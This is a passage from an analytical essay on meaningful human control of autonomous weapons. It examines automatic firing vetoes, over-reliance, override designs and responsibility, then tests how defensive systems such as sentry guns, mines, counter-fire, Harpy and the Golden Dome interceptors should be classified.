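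*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) gives the strictest definition, which requires people to make all the moral decisions and rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of such a decision. Whether to bomb a building with a red cross on its roof is a moral decision, and MinAI would change the outcome.

However, that definition need not cover every lock. The same work describes a spectrum from machines that carry out a person's moral decision to machines that make their own, based on how freely a machine can interpret its instructions. A firing cut-out that protects a ship's mast interprets nothing, because the shipyard fixed the blocked directions in advance. MinAI, by contrast, has to judge whether a man with his arms up is surrendering or climbing a wall. Even the strictest definition could therefore exempt the cut-out,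 but probably not MinAI.

The purposes that Amoroso and Tamburrini gave for human control also help in assessing a veto. A wrong veto seldom breaks the rules on attacks, because those rules rarely oblige anyone to fire. Accountability is still a concern, since people may die because a weapon did not fire. It is harder to tell whether a veto falls under their aim of leaving life-and-death decisions to a moral agent, because that depends on whether leaving someone undefended counts as deciding that they may die.

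The narrow reading is therefore right about Article 36's original demand, but it cannot show that nobody needs to answer for a veto.

### When a wrong veto costs lives

Suppose a soldier guarding a field hospital aims at a drone that is carrying a grenade low over the tents. The rifle's software detects the red cross on the tent behind the drone and blocks the shot, and the grenade kills three patients. The veto prevented a use of force, as supporters of the exemption say it would, but it harmed the people it was meant to protect.

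Devitt and colleagues call their version a safety net that "doesn't detract from anything that a human would do". Their own table of possible errors shows that this is too strong. The target is either protected or not, the operator perceives it as protected or not, and so does the machine, which makes eight combinations. If the operator thinks the target is protected, there is no shot to block. If the machine finds nothing protected, it does not interfere. The veto changes the result only in the two combinations where the operator wants to shoot and the machine detects something protected:

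| What the target is | Operator | Machine | Result of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Sees a lawful target | Detects protection | It prevents a wrongful strike |
| Not protected | Sees a lawful target | Detects protection | It stops a lawful strike |

Devitt and colleagues call the second case false protection and expect it to be infrequent. They describe the result as "military objective not achieved", which is a fair description of a bombing raid that does not happen, but not of the field hospital case.

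A defender of the exemption can reply that the enemy killed the patients, and that soldiers already use weapons that sometimes jam, yet nobody asks for meaningful human control over jams. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a jam is an accident that armourers try to eliminate, whereas a false veto results from a rule that somebody chose. The false veto will probably recur whenever a drone flies in front of a red cross, so people can foresee it and test for it. This is a good reason to make somebody responsible for the rule, but a weaker reason to require human approval each time the rule blocks a shot.

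A related objection is that the veto takes a decision away from the commander. A driver whose brakes come on by themselves is not in control of the car, even though the car is less likely to hit anyone. By the same reasoning, control over a weapon includes being able to fire it as well as stop it. Nuclear planners accept this when they insist that their weapons must always launch on a valid order. The definition in *Meaningful Human Command* also supports it, because it requires the operator to have "the necessary decision space", which an operator who cannot override a false veto lacks.

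The best reply is that armies want weapons that fire even without a treaty. Campaigners asked for human control to protect the people whom weapons might hit, and none of Article 36's three requirements guarantees that an ordered shot will be fired. This reply is persuasive for an air strike, which a commander can usually postpone. It is much weaker for a weapon that defends people against an attack already under way, because those people are in danger if it doesn't fire. An interceptor with a recognition veto therefore needs a quick override more than a bomber does.

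### Imitated protective signs

An enemy could stop such a weapon from attacking a tank by painting a red cross on it. Galliott and Scholz suggest that an army could ask the Red Cross whether it has anything at that location. Devitt and colleagues add that good software would detect the outline of the tank as well as the cross, and would report the conflict.

Galliott and Scholz's most useful answer is that MinAI would react only to "unexpected" protected objects, meaning those the planners had not already taken into account. If the planners study a truck with a red cross and conclude that it carries ammunition, they can in effect override the veto before launch by programming the weapon to ignore the cross. But if the truck is an ambulance, the software will not detect the mistake, because they have programmed it to ignore the only sign it could have recognised. The planners also cannot use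 this method to override the veto for a cross that the enemy paints after launch.

Galliott and Scholz discuss the concern that someone could paint a pattern that a weapon identifies as a red cross but people don't notice, or disguise a real cross so that only the weapon fails to detect it. The evidence they cite is about road signs. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs to look worn, and the software misclassified every one as a speed-limit sign. Another group used software that first located the sign and then classified it, and it made no errors. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick working from every angle and distance outside a laboratory, but that this needs more research.

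Galliott and Scholz also want countries to share the software and its training images openly, so that many people can test them and poorer armies can afford them. An enemy could then test its fakes on the same software. They accept that sharing would expose the software to countermeasures, but expect this to make it more secure in the long run.

The case for a veto still stands, because a weapon that is sometimes fooled by a fake cross may spare many real hospitals. But the claim that a veto only carries out what people have decided is weaker, because an enemy who paints a fake cross may decide when the veto operates.

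### When operators rely on the veto

The argument for exemption is based on comparing each shot with the same shot without a veto. This doesn't account for the possibility that soldiers will request different shots once they know the veto is there.

Suppose soldiers request 1,000 shots, of which 50 are wrongful, and the veto stops 90 per cent of the wrongful ones, so 5 get through. Now suppose the soldiers check their targets less carefully because they trust the software, and wrongful requests rise tenfold to 500. The veto then lets 50 through, as many as if the soldiers had no veto and had kept checking as carefully as before. The army also loses any lawful shots that the software blocks.

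If the veto stops a share *d* of wrongful requests, its benefit disappears when those requests grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*). A much smaller change in behaviour can cancel out a less effective veto.

| Share of wrongful requests stopped | Wrongful shots left out of 50 | Growth in wrongful requests that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5 | 100 times |
| 90% | 5 | 10 times |
| 50% | 25 | 2 times |
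| 18% | 41 | 1.22 times |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for MinAI. In the analysis that Devitt and colleagues cite, most errors involved civilians whom soldiers overlooked or mistook for fighters, and few civilians wear an emblem. If only a fifth of wrongful requests involve something on MinAI's list, and the software recognises 90 per cent of those, it stops 18 per cent of all wrongful requests. An increase of less than a quarter in wrongful requests would then cancel the benefit.

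These figures are invented, and nobody has published a trial that measures how soldiers' requests change when an automatic veto is in place. A tenfold increase seems unlikely among trained troops. An increase of a fifth is more plausible, because people in experiments readily followed a computer that was usually right. Galliott and Scholz themselves warn that operators who rely on a machine for hard decisions may lose their moral skills. Their warning is about more ambitious systems than MinAI, but it applies to any machine that soldiers expect to catch their mistakes.

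Commanders can notice the problem from the log of blocked shots. Suppose the veto also blocks 2 per cent of the 950 rightful requests, which is 19. The log shows 64 blocked shots at first, and 469 if wrongful requests rise to 500 while rightful ones stay at 950. The change would be much less obvious to an officer who looked only at completed strikes. Reviewing blocked shots is a form of human control over the veto, and it takes no time away from a soldier under fire.

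Fixed restraints can cause the same reliance. A gun crew that trusts a no-fire zone may stop checking whether the map is still right.

### How a veto becomes a trigger

A weapon with an automatic veto fires only if a person requests the shot and the machine permits it. If the person makes a new request for each shot, the machine can only block shots that the person requested. But if the request stays on, the machine's permission alone determines when the weapon fires.

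| How the person makes the request | What the machine's permission determines |
|---|---|
| A new trigger pull for each shot | Whether that shot happens |
| A held trigger, with one target that the person has chosen | When the shot happens |
| A held trigger, with several targets that the person has marked | When each shot happens, and possibly in what order |
| A request left on, with no target chosen | When the weapon fires, and at what |

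The wiring can be the same in all four rows, but in the last row the weapon has become an initiating system, or an automatic interceptor if it can fire only at incoming attacks.

This shows a weakness in MinAI's design that does not matter while people choose the targets. MinAI permits everything that is not on its short list of protected things. That makes it a cautious addition to an ordinary weapon, but it would be a very poor way to decide when to fire. If someone connected it to a gun with the request permanently on, the gun could fire at anything that did not display a red cross or appear to be surrendering.

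Some rifle sights already work as the second row describes. The best known is SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter. Armies buy it mainly to shoot down small drones. *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system* (Fiorenza) reports a British order for 500, enough for one in each platoon of an air assault brigade. *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) reports an American contract worth up to $150 million.

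*SMASH2000* (Gramegna, 2026) describes the steps for firing the rifle. The soldier puts the aiming mark on a target and presses a button to lock it. The computer tracks the target and calculates where a bullet would have to go. The soldier then pulls and holds the trigger, but the rifle fires only when the barrel points to where the target will be when the bullet arrives. An instructor at an American counter-drone school, quoted in *Drone busting* (Lange, 2025), says the wait can last from a few seconds to two minutes.

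People who know the sight describe it both as a veto and as a trigger. A British soldier told Fiorenza that it releases the trigger only if an optimum shot is possible, which makes it sound like a veto. But a supervisor at the American school told Lange that it "shoots when it's ready to shoot", and a US Army photograph caption in *U.S. Army tests C-UAS equipment in tactical scenarios during Project Flytrap* (Magana, 2025) refers to lock-on functions that "fire automatically at its targets".

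The manufacturer's language varies too. Smart Shooter's data sheet *SMASH 3000* (2024) lists a "Fire Block Mechanism" in the rifle's grip, while *SMASH 3000* (2026) lists a "Fire Timing Mechanism". It is unclear from the sheets whether this is the same part under a new name. Smart Shooter's *Special Forces* (2025), which promotes the sight for hostage rescues, describes the computer as making "the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire".

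Waser (2013) asked whether a "smart" rifle makes a decision or merely executes an algorithm that a responsible person has approved. SMASH, as Gramegna describes it, is closer to executing an approved algorithm. A person has chosen the target and can let go of the trigger at any time. The computer chooses only when to fire, and the moment of impact is uncertain for an ordinary torpedo too.

The delay still matters. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between a person's decision and its consequences, and on what might change meanwhile. The 2026 data sheet gives the sight a range of 300 metres against targets on the ground, so the target could be a man with a rifle, who can put it down within two minutes. The computer predicts only whether the bullet will hit, so the soldier has to keep judging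 whether the man is still a lawful target and let go of the trigger if he is not. If letting go takes half a second, a bystander running at 5 metres a second can cover 2.5 metres in that time.

A soldier holding a trigger is at least making a request that ends when the soldier lets go, whereas a switch would stay on after the soldier had looked away, fallen asleep or died. Designers who want the machine only to veto shots should therefore require continuous pressure on the trigger and limit how long a single pull remains in effect.

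They should also keep the choice of target separate from the request to fire. Janes reports that SMASH finds possible targets by itself and draws a box around each, but the soldier must select and lock one. If a software update locked the nearest target automatically, a soldier holding the trigger would be operating a weapon that selected its own targets.

An American rifle shows how designers can merge these steps. Modern Firearms' *Tracking Point* describes a rifle on which the shooter marks a target with one button and then holds the trigger as a general "permission to engage", while the computer picks the moment to fire. It adds that a shooter could, in theory, mark several people and sweep the rifle across them, and the rifle would fire at each in turn. DSIAC's *TrackingPoint's New 300BLK and Para-rescue DMR SR-25 Rifles* (2017) reports an update that lets the trigger pull mark the target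 as well. A person still points the rifle, but marking the target and permitting the shot, once separate decisions, now take a single trigger pull.

### Override designs and who answers for the result

If an automatic veto can be wrong, someone may need to be able to override it. The designs differ mainly in how quickly a person can do so and in what safeguards remain if that person is mistaken.

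| Design | If the veto is wrong | If the operator is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No override | The rightful shot never happens | The veto still prevents the wrongful shot |
| Override before launch, by listing expected signs | The shot happens only if planners foresaw the problem | The weapon ignores a real sign |
| Two people must agree | The shot may come too late | The second person may catch the mistake |
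| A switch on the weapon | The shot comes almost at once | Nothing else stops the shot |
| Advice only | The operator ignores the warning and fires | A warning is the only safeguard |

According to both data sheets, a SMASH user can switch instantly back to a plain sight, after which the rifle fires like any other. This suits a sight whose main purpose is accuracy. It would be less suitable for a veto meant to protect hospitals, because a soldier who is sure of the target would probably use the switch whenever the veto blocked a shot.

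*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian advisory system that identifies people and objects an operator must not target but leaves the decision to the operator. Because it only advises, it cannot issue a false veto, but the operator can ignore it.

The invented figures above show why a quick override can undo the benefit. Of the 64 shots blocked at first, 45 were wrongful and 19 rightful. The soldier believed all 64 were rightful, or would not have requested them, so being sure is no reason to override. Overriding every time would restore the 19 rightful shots but also allow the 45 wrongful ones. An override helps only if it adds something new, such as a second person, another camera or a closer look.

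A drone 300 metres away that flies at 20 metres a second arrives in 15 seconds. A soldier can flick a switch to override the veto in that time, but two people can hardly review the situation and sign off, as Arkin's governor would require. A sensible compromise would be a quick switch for shots at incoming drones and two-person approval for shots at buildings, vehicles and people, provided the weapon can detect which kind of shot the soldier intends.

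A different answer is to make the veto impossible to remove. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) proposes software that would stop owners of civilian weapons from using them to commit murder. It answers the objection that hackers would disable the software by saying that engineers could build the ethical controls into unchangeable hardware. That makes sense when the user is the danger, but less so for a soldier guarding a hospital, who is more likely to make a mistake than to intend murder and may be right when the machine is wrong.

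Responsibility should follow these choices. Devitt and colleagues hold that moral responsibility always rests with humans, and that a state must take "end-to-end responsibility" for its military software. That settles which state answers but leaves open which people do:

- If a wrongful shot gets through, the people who ordered it remain responsible. The machine's permission is no defence, because MinAI only checks for a few kinds of protection. The people who fielded the software share the blame if they told soldiers to rely on it.
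- If someone overrides a correct veto, that person answers for the shot, and the log makes it hard to plead ignorance.
- If a false veto costs lives and there was no usable override, the soldier is not to blame. The officials who set the threshold and approved the weapon are.
- If the veto stops a wrongful shot, nobody is hurt, but somebody still ordered it. An army that never asks why will probably see the order again.

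Galliott and Scholz want the legal review of a weapon with MinAI to assess the decisions built into it as well as its hardware. The officials who approve a veto therefore exercise most of the human control over it, months or years before it blocks a shot. They can do this properly only if units send them the veto's logs, including records of its errors.

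## Cases where defence and attack are hard to tell apart

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is easy to classify as defensive, and a drone that hunts for tanks as offensive. Most of the disagreement concerns weapons in between, such as a minefield along a border or a satellite that rams missiles soon after launch. People who call such weapons defensive rely on at least four different tests, which often conflict.

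### Four tests

Under the *target test*, a weapon counts as defensive if it aims at objects rather than people. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets are based on this distinction. The test covers only what the sensors are designed to detect, so a weapon can pass it and still kill people inside or near the object.

Under the *timing test*, an attack must already be under way, which can be hard to establish. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis, in Virginia, on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but could not determine their intent, and nobody had the authority to act (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*).

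Under the *place test*, the system must protect a bounded area rather than roam in search of targets. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, older sensor-triggered weapons were mostly "defensive" and often fixed in place near their operators. In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) similarly proposes that border robots be stationary and have a short range, so that they cannot strike deep into a neighbouring country.

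Under the *stop test*, a person must still be able to stop the strike, not just switch the machine off afterwards. Velez-Green describes two ways to disable a sentry gun, a remote signal and a switch on the gun itself, but admits that both might fail to save the first people it wrongly shoots.

In the table, "yes" always counts in favour of calling the weapon defensive.

| Case | Aims at an object? | Attack under way? | Protects a bounded place? | Can a person stop it? | Where the tests disagree |
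|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against a subsonic missile, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | They agree |
| Air defence against a crewed aircraft | Yes, with people inside | Often unclear | Yes, but with a long reach | Usually | The target is an object, but its crew may not be attacking |
| Sentry gun on a border | No | Often unclear | Yes | Depends on the mode | A fixed gun still aims at people |
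| Mines laid as a barrier | Only anti-vehicle mines | No | Yes | Rarely | The mines stay in place but do not wait for an attack |
| Automatic counter-fire | Unclear; it aims at a location | Yes | No | Only before it fires | The attack is real, but the shells land far away |
| Harpy against a radar | Yes | No | No | No | Only the target test favours it |
| Interceptor drone redirected to the ground | Depends on the new target | Usually not | No | While the link works | The same drone gets different answers against a drone and a truck |
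| Space-based interceptor | Yes | Probably | One country, from orbits over many | Barely | The target is a missile, but its destination may be uncertain |

### Crewed aircraft

A missile fired at a town is already an attack, but an approaching military aircraft may be about to drop a bomb, take photographs or turn back. The ICRC lists fighter jets among military objectives by nature, so its rule on targets would let an autonomous battery fire at one, even though the crew would probably die.

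Suppose a jet flies towards a town at 250 m/s and can release a glide bomb from 60 km away. A battery that detects the jet at 100 km has 160 seconds before the jet can release the bomb. If the commander waits for the release, he can be certain that an attack is under way, but the battery then has to hit a smaller target, and the jet can escape. If the battery fires when the jet is 80 km away, it destroys the jet before the bombing has begun.

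In wartime the commander may lawfully fire before an enemy fighter attacks, because the fighter is a lawful target whatever it is doing. But a battery that picks the jet and fires this early by itself is an initiating system, since its target is not an attack already under way. This is clearer at long range, where the same battery, placed near the front line, might hit a transport plane taking off from the enemy's own airfield.

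Holding fire led to deaths on the USS Stark, and again in January 2024 at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. An attack drone reached the outpost as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. If the returning aircraft had carried a pilot, defences operating under a rule that favoured automatic fire might have killed the pilot.

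A reasonable compromise is to allow automatic fire at objects that move like missiles and require a person's approval for anything that might have a crew. Aegis crews do something similar when they reserve their fully automatic mode for cruise missiles. The approach depends on the machine being able to distinguish missiles from crewed craft.

### Sentry guns and the SGR-A1

South Korea's SGR-A1 is a machine gun with cameras, heat and motion sensors, and software that detects people. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it for the border with North Korea, where a 250 km demilitarised zone (DMZ) separates the two armies. Velez-Green reports that it can spot a person two miles away by day, give a spoken warning, recognise a surrender and fire at up to 800 metres.

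It is disputed whether the gun could fire without a person's approval. Velez-Green trusts the reports that it could, which include a study for the US Office of Naval Research and the view of Arkin, who designed the ethical governor. He also cites the leader of Samsung's team, who said in 2007 that a human *should* make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green infers that the gun could make that decision itself, but the remark is equally consistent with a gun that needed approval.

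Samsung denied that the gun could fire automatically, and a spokesman repeated the denial in 2010. SIPRI also says the gun could only alert an operator, who then took control. As Velez-Green points out, neither Samsung nor South Korea could easily have admitted to an autonomous mode after the bad press the gun had received. The denials are therefore weak evidence, but many of the press reports may go back to the same early publicity, so the public record does not settle whether the gun could fire automatically.

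Sources also disagree about where the gun stood. Korea Peace Now (2020), a peace campaign, states that the military stationed it along the DMZ. SIPRI says that South Korea never deployed it in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, but tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq. Both accounts could be true if some of the guns stood just outside the zone. By 2017 South Korea had retired the gun.

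Velez-Green argues that a border gun with an autonomous mode would make war less likely, because a state is less tempted to invade if it expects to lose. Operators who had to approve every shot could not keep up with waves of attackers or with intrusions at several points at once. He thinks the risk to civilians in the DMZ is small because no civilians live there. For that reason, he reports, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the zone as an enemy.

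However, a person can enter the zone without attacking anyone. North Korean soldiers have defected across the border, and one who runs south to surrender may look much like an attacker. The law protects surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, so keeping civilians out of the zone is not enough, and the gun would also have to recognise every surrender.

SIPRI describes a legal dispute over fully autonomous sentry guns. Some lawyers say their use is always unlawful, because the guns react to heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Others would accept them where people can reasonably assume that no civilians are present, such as in the DMZ. The ICRC would ban them everywhere because they target people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, posted on its blog on 3 December 2026, renews the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

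### Mines laid as a barrier

A mine is like a very simple sentry gun, with a target profile that is often just a certain weight or pressure. The ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and observes that armies have used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons.

Armies have long regarded minefields as defensive because a minefield slows an invader and cannot advance into another country. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia.

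The place test supports classing mines as defensive, but a mine cannot detect whether an attack is under way, and unless it deactivates itself, it may explode years after the war ends. A state could reply that no attack takes place until an invader crosses the border. The ICRC's reading of the CCW's mine protocol counts against this reply, because under that reading several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

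An anti-vehicle mine passes the target test if a person's weight will not set it off. But a loaded bus may press on it about as hard as an army truck does, so its trigger could not reliably limit it to military objectives by nature. Armies can also use mines to attack. Aircraft can scatter them behind a retreating enemy to block its escape, and these may be the same mines an army would use to guard a border.

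### Automatic fire at the source of incoming shells

The method that Iron Dome uses to predict where a rocket will land also works backwards, to find the gun that fired a shell. If we ignore air resistance, a shell at height *h* that is climbing at speed *w* left the ground (√(*w*² + 2*gh*) − *w*) / *g* seconds ago. A shell 2,000 metres up, climbing at 200 m/s and moving forward at 250 m/s, left the ground 8.3 seconds ago, so the gun is about 2.1 km behind it.

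SIPRI reports that Trophy, the Israeli system that protects tanks, can also calculate where the shooter is. Armies normally pass such a location to gunners, who decide whether to shoot back. To make the return fire automatic, engineers would have to connect Trophy's calculation to a gun.

The main argument for doing so is speed. Suppose the gunners need 30 seconds to check the location and aim, their shell takes 50 seconds to arrive, and the remaining steps take about 8. The shell lands about 88 seconds after the enemy fired, and a mobile gun may have driven away by then. Without the check, it lands after about 58 seconds. Velez-Green makes the same argument about snipers, who may escape or shoot again while a robot waits for its operator's approval.

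Counter-fire passes the timing test more clearly than a sentry gun does, because the enemy has already fired. But the return shot does not stop the shells in the air. It targets the gun and its crew to prevent the next attack, so a system that fires it automatically is an initiating system. It would also fall outside the American exemption for local defence, which is limited to intercepting attacks.

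The target test gives no clear answer, because the radar finds only a location, and the presence of a gun there is an inference. If fighters launch a mortar shell from a hospital yard and leave, automatic counter-fire will hit the hospital. A stored no-fire zone could block that shot, but it would not protect a family walking past an unmarked house. An enemy who understood the system could choose where the counter-fire would land by firing from that place.

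### Harpy, a loitering weapon that attacks radars

Israel developed Harpy after its 1982 war with Lebanon, when it used anti-radiation missiles and decoy drones very successfully against air defences. The crew sends Harpy to a chosen area, where it detects radar signals, selects a radar and dives on it. SIPRI classes it as completely autonomous. Two later models, Harop and Harpy NG, also have a mode that keeps a person in control. Harpy NG can circle for nine hours. Korea Peace Now reports that South Korea bought 100 Harpys in 1997.

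Harpy attacks enemy radars, a mission SIPRI calls by its military name, suppression of enemy air defences. A supporter could still call Harpy defensive because those radars guide missiles that threaten friendly aircraft, so it may save aircrews' lives. A radar crew can also protect itself by switching off. But the radar may be helping to defend a town, and once it is off, bombers can fly in more safely.

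The ICRC counts radars among military objectives by nature, so its rule on targets would allow Harpy. But it also wants effective human supervision, which Harpy lacks. Elsewhere the ICRC cites loitering munitions as an example of the "offensive" autonomous weapons whose development concerns it. These two positions are consistent, because a radar can be a relatively safe choice of target for a machine even when the strike is part of an offensive.

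The United States, Germany and Britain each began developing loitering weapons that could attack autonomously, then cancelled them. SIPRI names controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason, along with cost and technical problems. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

### Interceptor drones sent against ground targets

An interceptor drone that rams an attack drone over a city passes the target and timing tests. If the interceptor's pilot turns it towards a supply truck instead, it no longer passes the timing test, even though its motor, camera and explosive are the same and its owner may still call it an interceptor.

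When a pilot picks the truck on a video feed, the drone is not an initiating system, because a person has chosen the target. It becomes one if its software searches for trucks and dives on them unaided. Engineers would need to give it a new target profile, and probably better recognition software, because a truck among trees is harder to pick out than a drone against the sky. Someone inspecting the drone from the outside would not see these changes.

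### Golden Dome and interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome is a planned American shield against missiles, aircraft and drones, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes its most disputed part, a fleet of satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. At that stage the missile has not yet released its warheads or any decoys.

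A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. Suppose they burn for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out a course, and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to arrive. That leaves 35 seconds for a decision, or 3.5 seconds per missile if ten are launched together. An interceptor that flies at 4 km/s covers 400 km in those 100 seconds, so one has to be within that distance at the right moment. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so the fleet has to be large. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) cites one estimate that it would take about 1,900 interceptors to keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that stopping ten intercontinental missiles launched almost at once would take about 7,800.

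The target is an object, usually a weapon. Whether an attack is under way is less certain, because a rocket that has just launched may be carrying a satellite or making a test flight. Its course becomes clearer as it climbs, but waiting uses up the 35 seconds. If an interceptor destroyed another country's satellite launcher by mistake, that country could reasonably see the strike as an attack.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, said in September 2026 that its control system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with a person approving each shot. He said it could become more automated as the threat grew. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, agree that a large attack would leave no time for a person to decide on each shot. They want people to write and rehearse the rules in advance, as Israel does for its automatic sirens. The comparison is imperfect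 because a false siren sends people to a shelter, while a mistaken interception destroys someone's rocket.

As of late 2026, the orbital interceptors are still in development. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Each team that passes the next stage will receive $126 million. The Pentagon wants an initial version of the whole shield, using mostly existing equipment, by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035.

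Golden Dome's finances and political future are uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion and the CBO at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. In November, Senate appropriators criticised the programme's reliance on one-off funding. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reports doubts that the programme will continue under another president.

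### How a change of mode undoes an exemption

A treaty might exempt a sentry gun on condition that a person approves each shot, but that condition might secure little if the gun can also fire by itself. DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II, another South Korean gun, to detect, warn and shoot by itself. Customers worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator supervises and another in which an operator must enter a password and give the order to fire. The gun kept its fully autonomous mode, although DODAAM told a journalist that every customer used the password mode, according to SIPRI.

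An inspector who finds the gun in password mode learns only how its owner has set it that day. A software update could change the mode overnight, or add people to the target profile of a gun that previously shot only at drones. States could require owners to keep logs, but an owner that breaks the rule may also falsify the log. If a rule covers every weapon that *can* select and engage targets, as paragraph 25 of the Geneva text does, inspectors don't need to know the current mode, but the exemption is also lost.

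Golden Dome's sliding scale of automation has a larger version of the same problem. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has grown, and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the shift to more automation. An adversary might, for example, stage a false alarm to push the system into automatic mode just before another country's satellite launch.

Physical limits are easier to verify than software. Suppose a steel stop keeps a gun's barrel at least 5 degrees above the horizontal. One kilometre away, the barrel's line of aim is at least 87 metres above level ground, so the gun cannot aim directly at a person there, whatever its software does. But it cannot aim at a drone flying 50 metres up until the drone is within about 570 metres. A drone approaching at 50 m/s would cover that distance in about 11 seconds. Armies that face low-flying drones would probably refuse such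 a stop.

Velez-Green's requirements of a fixed position and a short range are more practical, and inspectors could check both. He wants states to agree on ways to verify the use of defensive robots and on consequences for violations, because he accepts that some states might call their robots defensive while preparing to attack. These limits work well against a plan to invade with sentry guns, but checking them does not show whether a gun on the border fires without human approval.

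### How a shield can serve an attack

Trophy is an interceptor that protects a tank both when the tank guards a village and when it leads an invasion. A ship's defensive gun likewise remains an interceptor when it lets the warship sail close enough to bombard a coast.

With nuclear weapons, a defence's effect on the campaign can matter more than the interception itself. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, explain that a reliable shield is attractive because it would protect a state's cities and reduce its adversaries' leverage. Part of that leverage is the threat to strike back, and an adversary that loses that threat is less able to deter an attack.

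Suppose a country has 300 long-range missiles and its rival has a shield that can stop 20. If the country launches them all, 280 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of the missiles on the ground, only 15 remain, and the shield may stop them all. A shield too small to protect the rival from a full attack could therefore still protect it from retaliation after striking first.

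American supporters of a limited shield have other dangers in mind. Guetlein has said the first priorities are defending against attacks by smaller hostile states and surprise strikes on national leaders. But Lamb and Grego list "a ragged retaliation" among the smaller attacks that some experts want to defend against. This is the usual term for what an enemy can still launch after a first strike has hit its forces.

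Lamb and Grego doubt that any of this would work. They report that no American system has proven able to intercept even one missile or warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack, and they see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack. A defence that doesn't work would give a sensible government no reason to strike first, but its adversaries may still have to plan for the chance that it works, by building more missiles or launching them sooner in a crisis.

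Velez-Green's argument that a strong defence prevents war is most convincing for short-range guns fixed to a border, which cannot accompany an invading army or disarm an enemy. It is much weaker for a shield that covers a whole country, because such a shield can make a first strike more tempting. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this danger in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences and banned space-based ones. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Rules on human control could not replace it, because the danger remains even if a person approves every interception.

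### Target type or purpose

A defensive purpose is as poor a basis for exempting a weapon from meaningful human control as it is for an exemption from the law on attacks. Owners can claim that mines protect a border, counter-fire protects a base, and Harpy protects aircrews. Even if these claims are true, no one can tell from them what the weapon will hit. An army can also use the same weapon for a different purpose without modifying it.

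Target type is a better test for exemption than a commander's purpose. It excludes sentry guns and anti-personnel mines from the exemption, whatever their owners intend. It also applies to each use separately, so an interceptor drone loses its exemption when software directs it at a crowd. Investigators can examine the wreckage of a target after a strike, while a commander's purpose may leave no evidence. They would still find it hard to prove that a machine rather than a person had chosen the target.

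But a line drawn by target type does not separate defence from attack, since it permits Harpy as well as the ship's gun. This is acceptable if the aim is to keep machines from choosing people and civilian property as targets, but not if the aim is to permit only defence. The line also gives less protection than it appears to when the target has people inside. Azerbaijan used Harops in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, reportedly with a person in control, and SIPRI's list of what they hit includes a bus full of volunteers. The ICRC's rule would have kept an autonomous weapon from choosing the bus, because a bus is not military by nature, but it would not protect the crew of a fighter jet or an armoured personnel carrier.

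States that want to permit only defence would need to add the timing test, which would let a machine fire by itself only at an object that is already attacking. That would rule out Harpy, as well as automatic fire against most crewed aircraft until they release a weapon. It would still permit orbital interceptors if the software could tell an attacking missile from a satellite launch in time, though nobody has yet shown that it can.
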